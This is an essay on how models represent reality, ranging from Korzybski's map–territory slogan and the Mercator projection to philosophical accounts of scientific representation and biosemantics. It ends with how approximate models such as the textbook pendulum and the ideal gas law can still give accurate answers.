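# Models and Reality: Representation, Limited Evidence and Reasoning from Approximate Models

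## What does it mean to say that the map is not the territory?

A model is anything someone uses to represent part of the world and reason about it. A street map is a model, and so are equations for the tides, a doctor's mental picture of how an illness progresses, and the probabilities a computer program has learned from data. The part of the world a model represents is its target. Many writers call the model the "map" and its target the "territory", after the Polish-born engineer Alfred Korzybski's 1931 remark that a map is not the territory.

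The user of a model is an agent, meaning anything that forms expectations and chooses actions based on them. People and animals are agents, and research communities and machines can be too. Agents reason with their models mainly by deduction and induction. Deduction draws out what the premises already imply, so if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A driver whose map shows a single road from A to C, running through B, can deduce that the trip will pass through B. If a flood has since washed that road away, the deduction is still valid, but the map is wrong and the driver cannot get through. Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone who has met heavy traffic on that road every Friday expects it next Friday. Inductive conclusions can be wrong even when all the evidence for them is true, so agents hold them with varying confidence. Probability, understood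 as degree of belief, measures that confidence on a scale from 0, for certainty that a statement is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true.

### Korzybski's three cities

Korzybski settled in the United States after the First World War and developed a doctrine called General Semantics, about how language misleads people. He introduced his map analogy in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931 and reworked the passage for his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). The map historian Matthew Edney transcribes both versions in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a 2026 essay on his blog, Mapping as Process.

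Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. Korzybski imagined a map that placed Paris between Dresden and Warsaw. The cities are right but their order is wrong. Anyone who travelled by this map would waste effort, and in a war, or on the way to fetch a doctor, the mistake could be disastrous. Korzybski said that the map and the territory differ in structure, by which he meant the relations among things, such as their order.

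In his best-known sentence, from 1933, Korzybski wrote that a map "is not the territory it represents", but that a correct map has a structure similar to the territory's, which "accounts for its usefulness". The point about structure makes this more than a warning, because it explains why anyone should trust a map that is so unlike the territory. He added, borrowing from the philosopher Josiah Royce, that an ideally correct map would have to contain a map of itself.

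The mathematician Eric Temple Bell gave a more exact account of "similar structure" in the same year, in a book attacking numerology. Suppose each man in a group is given a number so that one man is older than another exactly when his number is greater. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence an isomorphism. Anyone with the list can settle questions about who is older by comparing numbers. No one would conclude that the men are numbers, but Bell complained that numerologists made this sort of inference. The correspondence also covers only the relation used to construct it. If the numbers are simply ranks, a difference of one may stand for a week or for thirty years, so subtracting them doesn't show how many years apart two men are. Philosophers dispute whether shared structure is enough to make one thing a model of another.

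People who quote Korzybski today are often quoting his popularizer, the English professor S. I. Hayakawa. Hayakawa (1940), in *Language in Action*, a textbook that first appeared in 1939, ended with a page of rules to memorize. The first rule has three parts: a map is not the territory it stands for, a map does not represent all of a territory, and people can go on making maps of maps indefinitely, "with or without relationship to a territory". The rule leaves out Korzybski's idea of similar structure. Edney treats this as a wholesale rewriting of Korzybski, and later commentators did take the three parts for Korzybski's own premises, but the idea is missing only from the summary. In an early chapter Hayakawa insists that a map is useless to a traveller unless it accurately shows how places are related to one another, which he too calls "the structure of the territory". His example is a lake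 that a mapmaker draws with a big dent for artistic reasons, which does no harm until somebody plans a trip by the map. Readers who remembered only the rules were left without this account of what makes a map useful.

Edney's main criticism on Mapping as Process is that the whole metaphor rests on a naive idea of maps, held by the general public but not by specialists. According to this idea, all maps are essentially the same kind of thing, a reduced picture of the earth's surface that could in principle be perfected and is meant for guiding travel. Only someone who thought a map ought to be a perfect copy could be surprised that it is not the territory. Edney also points out that Korzybski shifts between language as a whole system and particular statements made in it, as if both were "maps" in the same sense.

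This criticism seems right about Korzybski's ideal map and about much of what his followers made of it. It is weaker against the claim about structure, which doesn't depend on the ideal of a perfect copy or on the assumption that all maps serve the same purpose. Also, not everyone in 1933 held the naive view. Bell, in a passage Edney also transcribes, pointed out that a single territory has road maps, geological maps, sociological maps and dozens more, each useless for the purposes of the others.

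### Maps at full scale

In *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), Lewis Carroll takes the ideal of a perfect copy literally. A foreign visitor called Mein Herr asks the narrator for the largest map scale that would be really useful, and the narrator suggests about six inches to the mile. Mein Herr says his countrymen soon went past that, to six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards, and finally a mile to the mile. They have never spread out the last map because the farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight. The people now use the country as its own map, which Mein Herr says does nearly as well.

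Borges's one-paragraph story *On Exactitude in Science*, presented as an extract from a book of 1658, describes an empire whose cartographers drew a map of one province as large as a city, and then a map of the empire as large as a province. Still not satisfied, they made a map the size of the empire that matched it point for point. Later generations, less devoted to cartography, judged the map useless and abandoned it to the weather, and animals and beggars now live in what is left of it.

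A map saves its reader work because it leaves out most of the country's detail, and Carroll's scales show how that saving disappears as the map grows. At six inches to the mile, a ten-mile walk takes up five feet of paper, and a person can see all of it while standing still. At six yards to the mile, it takes up sixty yards. At a mile to the mile, the reader has to walk ten miles to find out where the route leads, and every question that was hard to answer in the country is equally hard to answer on the map.

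Full-size copies are sometimes very useful, but only because they differ from the original in some way that matters to the user. Engineers crash whole cars to learn how other cars of the same make will behave, and pilots train in replica cockpits. The test car has no people in it, and a pilot's mistake in the replica cannot cause a real crash. A duplicate that was as expensive, dangerous and hard to access as the original would be no more useful than Borges's map.

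### The Mercator projection

Besides leaving things out, any flat map of the world has to distort what it shows. The projection that Gerardus Mercator published in 1569 is the standard example, because a short calculation gives the size of its distortion.

On a globe of radius R, the circle of latitude φ has circumference 2πR cos φ, so the circles shrink towards the poles. Mercator's projection draws them all as wide as the equator, which stretches east–west distances at latitude φ by a factor of 1/cos φ, or sec φ. If north–south distances were left unchanged, shapes would be squashed, and a north-east course would no longer make an angle of 45 degrees with the meridian. Mercator therefore stretched north–south distances by the same factor at each latitude. This preserves angles and the shapes of small regions, but it multiplies the area of a small region at latitude φ by sec² φ. That factor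 is 1 at the equator, 2 at 45 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and nearly 15 at 75 degrees.

This trade-off was useful to sailors. As Shendruk (2026) explains in *The UN challenges five centuries of cartography*, any straight line on the map is a line of constant compass bearing, so a navigator can rule a line between two ports, measure its angle and steer by it. The map is a poor guide to the relative sizes of countries, however. Greenland looks about as big as Africa, Shendruk notes, but is 14 times smaller. This distortion follows from the formula. Greenland runs from about 60 to above 83 degrees north, so the map enlarges areas fourfold at its southern tip and more than sixtyfold on its northern coast, while most of Africa lies where the factor is close to 1.

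No flat map can keep both angles and relative areas. A map that keeps angles stretches equally in all directions at each point. If it also kept relative areas, the stretch would be the same at every point, and the whole map would have a single scale. But a flat map of the Earth can't have a single scale. The equator is a circle around the North Pole with a radius of about 10,000 kilometres, measured over the ground, and a circumference of about 40,000. On a flat sheet, a circle with that radius has a circumference of nearly 63,000 kilometres. So a mapmaker has to give something up, and the choice depends on what the map is for.

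The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses different projections for different maps. It relied on one projection for decades and then switched to sixteen, according to its *Map projections used by the U.S. Geological Survey*. For its detailed maps it chose projections that preserve angles, which show the shapes of small areas correctly but have the correct scale only along one or two lines. Snyder (1987), in *Map Projections*, the agency's working manual, adds that the National Atlas uses projections that preserve areas or certain distances.

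The same choice became a diplomatic matter on 4 September 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 1 for a resolution called "Correct the Map", with the United States casting the only vote against it (Bright, 2026, *The U.N. backs a new world map*). The resolution is non-binding (allAfrica, 2026, *New World Map Makes Africa Look Bigger*), although some coverage gave the impression that the UN had replaced one world map with another. Elibert (2026), in *United Nations Votes to Adopt World Map*, describes its content more narrowly than his headline does: it encourages governments, schools and technology companies to use equal-area projections when relative size matters. The best-known candidate, the Equal Earth projection of 2018, gives countries their true relative sizes but makes Africa and other continents look somewhat stretched or squashed, as the side-by-side comparison in Political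 Geography Now's *Africa and the World Map* (2026) shows.

We therefore can't say how wrong a map is until we know what it is for. A Mercator map gives a navigator exactly the right bearing, but a pupil who uses it to compare the sizes of Greenland and Africa will be wrong by a factor of 14. Hayakawa remarked that people can get a false map into their heads by misreading a true one, which is a fair description of the pupil's mistake. Accuracy is still not a matter of taste, because once the purpose has determined which relations the map must get right, whether it gets them right depends on the territory. The map with Paris in the middle would be wrong for any traveller's purpose.

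### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who says that the map is not the territory may mean that a model is a different thing from its target, that it leaves things out, or that it is false. A good argument for one of these claims need not support the others.

Practically every model is a different thing from its target, and this implies nothing about its accuracy. A duplicate key is a different object from the original but opens the same door. The claim that the map is not the territory is a warning against confusing a representation with what it represents, as Bell's numerologists do. Hayakawa describes a chimpanzee that makes a similar mistake. It has learned to drive, and it stops when the light is red even if it is halfway across the junction, because it takes the light to be "stop" itself rather than a sign for stopping.

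Omission is nearly as universal, but a statement can leave things out and still be completely true. The statement that Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw is true, though it omits almost everything about Europe. The danger is that a reader will assume that whatever is missing from the map is also missing from the territory. Bell imagined a driver who trusts a map after dark, when a careless cartographer has failed to mark a precipice that crosses the highway. He thought it riskier still to guess what lies beyond the edge of the map, as explorers do when they see a river running smoothly across a known plateau and take their canoes downstream into unknown country.

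A false model attributes to its target a feature that the target lacks. Neither of the other two claims implies that a model is false, so a critic has to show it case by case. Korzybski's reordered cities are false on any ordinary reading. Mercator's projection is harder to classify. It is false if a reader takes it as a picture of relative sizes, but its distortion follows a known rule, so a reader can recover the true proportions by dividing the area of each small region by sec² of its latitude. No such rule recovers the true order of the cities from Korzybski's map, which puts Paris in the middle, so the traveller needs a different map or a look at the country itself to correct it.

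## What makes one thing a representation of another?

An engineer can find cracks in an aeroplane wing by studying a photograph of it. The photograph represents the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph, even though they resemble each other equally. Since the early 2000s, philosophers of science have argued about what makes one thing represent another and why the relation usually runs one way.

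A model can represent something inaccurately. In 1904 the physicist J. J. Thomson modelled the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. He was wrong about where the positive charge lies, but his model still represented the atom, because a model can be wrong only about something it represents.

An account of representation must therefore allow for models that misrepresent, and give the relation a direction. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation* (2022), add that it must explain how people can study a model and draw conclusions about its target, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. The word "atom" refers to atoms, but nobody can learn anything about atoms by examining the word. They also want an account to make sense of models that have no target, such as a model of a ship that nobody ever builds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific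 Representation* (2016), also by Nguyen and Frigg, sets much the same conditions. They defend an account of their own, so their verdicts on rival accounts need some checking.

### Stipulation

The simplest answer is that one thing represents another because somebody decides that it does. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* (2006), argue that the salt shaker on a dinner table can represent Madagascar if a diner stipulates that it does. They generalize the philosopher Paul Grice's account, which explains what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the belief the speaker intends to produce in a hearer. On their view, pictures, signals and scientific models all get their power to represent from mental states.

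One of their examples is the signal that Paul Revere and a friend arranged in Boston in 1775: one lantern in a church tower if the British came by land, two if by sea. If the British had come by sea and the friend had hung only one lantern, Revere would have formed a false belief, but the lantern would still have been a signal about the British. So stipulation allows misrepresentation. It also has a direction, because stipulating that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar does not make Madagascar stand for the salt shaker.

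Stipulating that a salt shaker represents Madagascar does much less for surrogative reasoning, since the diner can't learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker. Suppose the shaker stands to the right of the pepper mill, and the diner infers that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this inference also requires the mill to stand for Mozambique and right to stand for east. Callender and Cohen reply that usefulness is a separate, practical matter. An upturned right hand is a convenient map of Michigan because it has roughly the state's shape. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but less conveniently.

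Callender and Cohen seem right that it takes very little for one thing to be about another. But most people who ask how models represent want to know how the hand differs from the salt shaker, and they leave that question to others. In *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017), Brandon Boesch adds that one person's decree is not enough in science, where a community's practices establish what a model represents. In *True Griceanism* (2021), Quentin Ruyant tries to repair the view by arguing that Grice's own strategy, properly applied, can distinguish mere symbols from informative models and account for the community's role.

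### Similarity and shared structure

Unlike stipulation, similarity seems to explain how people can learn about a target by examining a model, since the two share features. But similarity can't explain why the photograph represents the wing and not the reverse, because the pattern of lines they share makes each similar to the other. Everything is also similar to itself, though few things represent themselves. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made both objections.

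Shared structure has the same problem. Bell's list matches men to numbers by age, so that one number is greater than another exactly when its man is older. This matching works equally well in reverse. In general, an isomorphism from A to B is a pairing f that uses every member of both sets exactly once and preserves the relations among their members. The reversed pairing, f⁻¹, is then an isomorphism from B to A. If isomorphism were enough for representation, the men would also represent the list.

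Some philosophers have proposed looser mappings that lack this symmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* explains that one such mapping, a homomorphism, need not be one-to-one. For example, a list giving only the decade of each man's birth keeps their order but groups some of them together, so it is impossible to go from the decades back to the men without more information. But every structure maps onto itself, so everything would still represent itself.

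Shared structure also cannot determine which target a model is about, because the same equation describes a swinging pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit. Similarity can arise by accident. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no intention of drawing him, so Putnam denied that it has made a picture of him.

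Nguyen and Frigg think misrepresentation is the worst problem for resemblance accounts. If a model could represent its target as having a feature only by sharing that feature, no model could be mistaken about it. Korzybski's map, which puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw, would not represent the cities as being in that order, because the real cities aren't. Wright (2024), reviewing their book in *James Nguyen and Roman Frigg*, replies that a defender of resemblance need not say that every representation is accurate. Perhaps a model represents its target through some resemblances, and is inaccurate when they are too few or too slight. This explains how a map can be accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others. It is less clear how it explains why the misplaced Paris is a claim about Paris, and it doesn't help with the ant.

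Structural accounts face a further difficulty, because a physical target does not come already sorted into objects and relations. In a family made up of a grandfather, his daughter and her son, the relation "is a descendant of" gives one structure, and the property "plays a musical instrument" gives another. Someone has to choose which structure a model should match. This problem is related to Max Newman's 1928 objection to the idea that we know only the world's structure.

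Few philosophers now think that bare similarity makes something a representation. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, writes that the scientist does the representing, by using a model to represent some aspect of the world for some purpose. When James Watson used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA, he claimed that the two had similar spatial arrangements, not that DNA contains tin. Such a claim has a direction and can be false, so Giere's version escapes most of the objections. But in this version the scientist's claim makes the model a representation, and similarity is only what the scientist claims.

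Even as the content of the claim, similarity doesn't cover every case. Giere calls it perhaps the most important way of using models but "probably not the only way". On the map of the London Underground, a light blue line stands for the Victoria line. Passengers who change trains at Oxford Circus use the map's pattern of connections, which the railway shares. They also use the colour, although the Victoria line is not light blue in any relevant sense.

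### Inference

The philosopher Mauricio Suárez starts from surrogative reasoning, which means using a model to reason about its target. *An inferential conception of scientific representation* (2004) gives two necessary conditions for a model to represent a target. The model's "representational force" must point to the target, and the model must allow people to draw inferences about the target. The direction of this force depends on how a community uses the model, according to *Inference and Representation*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The account allows for error, because an inference can be false, and it covers models whose targets don't exist.

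Suárez deliberately declines to explain further what representational force is or why the inferences work. Wright objects that it is circular to explain the direction of representation by saying that models point. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, try to do without representational force by saying that a model represents a target when it supports scientifically justified answers to questions about that target. Their critics doubt that anyone can say which answers are justified without already assuming that parts of the model stand for parts of the target. This account is also stricter than the others, because a salt shaker that only marks a place would not count as a representation.

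### A ship in a towing tank

Frigg and Nguyen's own account is called DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. Their main example is a model ship. Suppose a shipbuilder needs to know how much resistance a 200-metre liner will meet at 10 metres per second, and she has a 1:100 wooden model, 2 metres long.

She first uses the model to denote the liner, much as a name denotes its bearer, and the model's front end to denote the liner's bow. This makes the relation one-way, because using a piece of wood to stand for a ship doesn't make the ship stand for the wood. She also interprets features of the wood as features of a ship. This is almost trivial for a model ship, but the economists Phillips and Newlyn modelled an economy with a machine of pipes and tanks, in which the flow of water stood for the flow of money. Nguyen and Frigg define a model as an object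 together with such an interpretation. A model of a ship that nobody builds denotes nothing but still has an interpretation, so they call it a "ship-representation".

An object exemplifies a feature when it has the feature and also refers to it. A paint shop's swatch of royal blue exemplifies the colour but not the rectangular shape, though it has both. Context determines which of its features an object exemplifies. In the towing tank, the wooden hull exemplifies its resistance to the water, which the shipbuilder can measure, but in a travel agent's window it would not.

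The measured resistance is not the liner's resistance, and the shipbuilder needs a rule, which Nguyen and Frigg call a key, to convert one into the other. She takes hers from William Froude, a British engineer who studied the problem in the nineteenth century. Froude separated a hull's total resistance into friction with the water and the resistance that comes from making waves:

total resistance = frictional resistance + wave-making resistance.

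The waves a ship makes depend on its speed, so she must first choose how fast to tow the model. A ship moving at speed V makes waves with a length of 2πV²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 metres per second the liner's waves are about 64 metres long, or just under a third of its length. The model makes the same pattern when its waves are about 64 centimetres long, which happens at 1 metre per second. In general, the speeds of the ship and the model must be in the same ratio as the square roots of their lengths.

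Suppose the model meets a total resistance of 1.5 newtons at 1 metre per second. To find the frictional part she uses a formula that Froude worked out by dragging planks through a tank in Torquay:

frictional resistance = f × S × V^1.825.

Here S is the area of hull under water, and f depends on the hull's roughness and length. If the formula gives 1.2 newtons for the model, wave-making accounts for the other 0.3. Froude found that at matching speeds wave-making resistance is proportional to the amount of water each hull displaces. The liner is 100 times as long, wide and deep as the model, so it displaces a million times as much water, and its wave-making resistance is 300,000 newtons. Friction grows more slowly than this, so she applies the friction formula directly to the liner. If the result is 600,000 newtons, the total is 900,000. Multiplying the model's total by the scale of 100 would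 have given 150 newtons, which is far too little, and multiplying it by a million would have given 1.5 million, two-thirds too much. Towing tanks still separate the two parts. *Resistance Test*, a procedure from the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC), also adjusts the friction figure by a factor that depends on the hull.

Finally, the shipbuilder imputes the converted feature to the target, the liner, by ascribing to it a resistance of 900,000 newtons. If she is wrong, she has used the model to misrepresent the liner. The London map works the same way, with a key that pairs colours with railway lines.

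A defender of similarity can point out that the model and the liner have the same shape and make the same wave pattern, and that the test would fail if they didn't. Nguyen and Frigg accept this, but answer that the shipbuilder can't tell from the resemblance alone what number to write down. This seems a good reason to include a key in the account, but not to dismiss resemblance, which is part of why this particular key works.

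Wright objects that DEKI makes denotation necessary for representing a target, although a model without a target denotes nothing. He doubts that calling such a model a ship-representation removes the tension, and suggests that Nguyen and Frigg give up the claim that denotation is the core of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from Millson and Risjord, that DEKI doesn't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. A shipbuilder whose key was "multiply everything by 100" would meet all four conditions. This is partly right, because a model with a bad key is still a model of the ship. But it means that the four conditions can't show whether a model deserves trust. In the ship's case, the grounds for trust come from Froude's experiments.

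### Representation without an interpreter

All of these accounts rely on people who can already think about the target. The shipbuilder can use a piece of wood to denote a liner only because she has thoughts about the liner. Callender and Cohen acknowledge that their view only moves the problem back to mental states, and they find no consensus on how to solve it there. Supposing that something inside the head interprets those states would not help, because the interpreter's own states would also need explaining.

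Causation looks more promising, because it doesn't need an interpreter and it runs in one direction. A tree adds a ring every year, so its rings indicate its age whether or not anybody counts them. But if a state represents whatever causes it, misrepresentation becomes impossible.

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reported that some fibres in the frog's optic nerve responded strongly when a small dark object moved across the frog's field of view. Frogs snap at almost any such object, including a lead pellet. If the state that makes a frog snap represents whatever causes that state, then it represents flies or pellets, and a frog that swallows lead has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the frog is the standard example.

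In Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is a fly only if, given the signal, the probability that it is a fly is 1. By this definition, information cannot be false, so a state that can be false must do more than carry information.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A stuck fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty misrepresents the fuel level, because its function is to indicate that level. The gauge gets its function from its designers, but Dretske argued that an animal's inner states can acquire such functions through learning. Suppose a rat has an inner state that occurs when a tone sounds, and the rat gets food if it presses a bar during the tone. As the rat learns, the state comes to make it press the bar because the state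 has indicated the tone. The state then has the function of indicating the tone, and if some other noise triggers it, it misrepresents that noise as the tone.

Ruth Millikan based her account of representation on natural selection in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and *Biosemantics* (1989). A heart has the function of pumping blood because the pumping done by ancestral hearts helps to explain why there are hearts today. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. On her account, a signal represents the condition that had to hold in the world for the systems that use the signal to do their job in the way that led to their selection. Snapping helped a frog's ancestors to survive when there was food in front of them, so the state that triggers the snap represents food, and it is false when a pellet sets it off. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. Beavers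 slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and the slap means danger even if most of the alarms are false.

Both accounts make what a state represents depend on its history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate would walk to his house and greet his friends, yet on Millikan's account nothing in its head would represent anything, because its parts have no history to give them functions. Millikan accepted this. Critics think the case shows that representation depends on what a creature can do now, but they then need another way to say when one of its states is in error.

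### What the frog's state represents

Millikan said that the frog's state represents food. Others say that it represents flies, or only something small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection can't determine which description is correct. Nearly all the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were flies, so a frog that aimed at flies would have eaten nearly the same meals, and left about as many offspring, as one that aimed at small dark moving things.

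Followers of Millikan can reply that the two descriptions play different causal roles. The specks nourished the frog because they were food, and snapping at dark specks would never have spread if they had all been grit. But the frog's eye responded to the specks because they were small, dark and moving, not because they were nutritious, so evolutionary history also seems to support the rival answer.

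Karen Neander defended a version of that answer in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), drawing on Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with toads. Ewert showed toads strips of cardboard. A toad would try to catch a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored the same strip when it stood upright and moved sideways. Neander argued that the toad's visual state represents what its visual system evolved to respond to, which is a visible shape moving in a certain way. On this view, a toad that snaps at cardboard has seen it correctly, even though the cardboard isn't food. A toad can still misrepresent what it sees, because Ewert found that damage to one region of the brain makes toads try to catch large moving objects that a healthy toad would avoid.

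The disagreement is about what the content of a state is supposed to explain. Neander's answer helps explain how the toad's visual system works, while Millikan's helps explain why acting on its signals has been good for toads. Dretske had suggested a way to narrow the choice for animals that can learn new signs of the same thing, such as a smell or a sound that also means food. No single sign is common to all the occasions on which such an animal responds, but the food is. This argument doesn't apply to a frog that relies on one fixed visual cue.

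Daniel Dennett, in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), argued that there is not always an exact answer to what something represents. He imagined keepers who rescue the last frogs of a species and feed them by shooting food pellets past them. The first frogs to snap at the pellets are using a fly detector on the wrong objects. After many generations in which only good pellet-catchers survive, it is natural to call the same organ a pellet detector, although no frog was the first to have one.

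## How can a model known to be false give true answers?

In 1976 the British statistician George Box wrote that all models are wrong, and he soon added that some are useful. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, argued that it would be very remarkable if a simple model represented any real system exactly. His example was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which links the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed quantity of gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a useful approximation, and it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box wrote that there is no need to ask whether such a model is true, and that the answer must be no if truth means the whole truth.

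This argument confuses omission with falsehood. A model can leave out a great deal without being false. The gas law is false as well as incomplete, because it gives a slightly wrong pressure for almost every real gas.

Box also explained why statisticians can't escape the problem by adding detail. Suppose they assume that measurement errors follow the usual bell curve. A critic may object that large errors are more common than the curve allows, that the curve should be lopsided, or that each error depends on the one before, and there is no end to such objections. In 1976 Box advised statisticians to look for what is importantly wrong, and not to worry about mice when there are tigers about. Ignoring the dependence between errors can be an important mistake. In one published example, it inflated the usual measure of statistical significance about tenfold.

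Some statisticians dislike the saying. David Cox thought it unhelpful, because the word "model" already implies simplification. Mark van der Laan called it "complete nonsense", according to a letter in Amstat News (2015) that defends Box. People can use the saying to excuse any model, since it doesn't specify which models are useful or why.

Valid reasoning from a false premise can lead to a true conclusion. Someone who believes that whales are fish, and knows that fish live in water, can correctly conclude that whales live in water. This is luck, because the same premise would lead them to conclude that whales have gills. An agent who relies on a false model needs some reason to think that its falsehoods make little difference to the answer.

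### The textbook pendulum

A pendulum shows how large that difference can be. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the centre, and if nothing else slows it down, its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

No elementary formula solves this equation, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The solution is then a simple oscillation with a period of

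T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

which is about two seconds for a pendulum one metre long. The formula doesn't mention the size of the swing, so a wide swing should take exactly as long as a narrow one.

The textbook pendulum equation replaces sin θ with θ. This is inaccurate for every swing, because θ is larger than sin θ at any angle above zero. The equation therefore makes the pull towards the centre too strong and the predicted period too short. At 20 degrees, or 0.349 radians, the sine is 0.342, so the pull is about 2 per cent too strong. The error in the period is smaller, because the period depends on the square root of the pull and the weight spends much of its time at angles below 20 degrees.

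The true period follows from the conservation of energy. The height the weight has lost gives its speed at each angle, and adding up the time it spends at each angle gives the period, as Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, show. The sum has no simple closed form, but Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, writes it as a series:

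T = T₀ (1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …), where x = sin(θ₀/2)

and θ₀ is the angle at the end of the swing. The results are as follows.

| Angle at the end of the swing | True period ÷ textbook period | Textbook period too short by |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1.008 | 0.8% |
| 45° | 1.040 | 3.8% |
| 60° | 1.073 | 6.8% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 15.3% |

Whether these errors matter depends on what the formula is used for. A student with a stopwatch typically makes an error of about 0.1 per cent, and Lima and Arun calculate that the formula's own error is larger than this for swings wider than 7 degrees. The timing error also grows with each swing. At 45 degrees, according to *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018), the textbook pendulum is half a period out of step after about 13 swings, so it is at one end of its swing when the real one is at the other.

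We can work out how far off an approximation could be without knowing the right answer. Every term in Gatland's series is positive, so stopping early always gives too short a period. Gatland also gives a way of adjusting the last term that always makes the period too long. At 60 degrees, keeping three terms gives 1.0713 without the adjustment and 1.0742 with it, so someone who didn't know the true figure of 1.0732 could still find it to within 0.3 per cent.

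Even the "true" period in the table is calculated for a pendulum with a weightless rod and no air around it. Lima and Arun tested the calculation with a lead weight on a metre and a half of sewing thread, which they timed with a laser. They rejected nylon cord because it stretched, and chose a small, heavy weight to reduce the effect of the air. The remaining false assumptions hardly mattered for a pendulum built this way, and the measured periods lay close to the calculated curve at swings of up to 90 degrees.

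### Approximation and idealization

Replacing sin θ with θ can be understood as giving an inexact description of the real pendulum or an exact description of a different pendulum. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, calls the inexact description an approximation. He defines an idealization as another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. A clay brick can be an idealization of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but not for studying how they float.

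Norton's simplest example is a body falling through thin air. Its speed after a time t is

v = gt − gkt²/2 + …,

where k measures the air's resistance. If k is small, v = gt is nearly right early in the fall, and is an approximation. Someone who goes on to imagine a body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right, has introduced an idealization. The pendulum allows the same step. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens found that a weight whose string wraps against suitably curved cheeks as it swings takes the same time for wide and narrow swings, as the textbook formula requires.

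This step is not always possible. Norton shows why by extending shapes to infinity. As a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with a half-sphere on each end, gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a very long capsule.

As a sphere's radius r grows, the ratio of its area to its volume, 3/r, approaches zero, so zero is a good approximation for a huge sphere. But the approximation describes no possible system. An infinite sphere can't exist, because a sphere is the set of points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far away.

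A limit can also exist and be misleading. Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ever longer ellipsoid, whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder in place of a very long ellipsoid would give a ratio about 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

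Norton applies this to boiling and other abrupt changes of state. In the standard theory, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from its particles, a perfectly sudden change occurs only with infinitely many particles. Norton argues that to explain why a kettle boils, the theory needs only the limit of the properties of finite bodies, not an infinite body of water, as some physicists and philosophers have concluded. With some 10²³ particles, the change is so steep that no observer could tell it from a jump. An infinite system may be a worse guide to the kettle, because it can behave in ways that finite systems can't. For example, Norton shows that an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving by itself, violating the conservation of energy.

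### Idealizations to remove and idealizations to keep

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin described what he called Galilean idealization, after Galileo's practice of ignoring friction and air resistance. Scientists simplify a problem so that they can solve it, then put the complications back. If this improves the answers, scientists have reason to think the simple model was right about the factors it included.

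The ideal gas law is a good example. It treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added two constants for each gas: a for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up. For one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) his equation is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

which turns into the ideal law when a and b are zero. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations differ by less than half a per cent. If the same gas is squeezed into half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 50 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation about 40. So the more detailed equation shows where the simpler one is safe, namely at low pressures and high temperatures.

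In other cases scientists do not intend to put the details back. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean idealization from a minimalist kind, in which a model keeps only the factors that make a difference to what it is meant to explain. The standard example is the Ising model of 1920, a grid of points that each have the value "up" or "down" and tend to match their neighbours. It was meant to model magnets, but physicists later reinterpreted it as a model of a fluid, where "up" means that a molecule occupies the point and "down" means that the point is empty.

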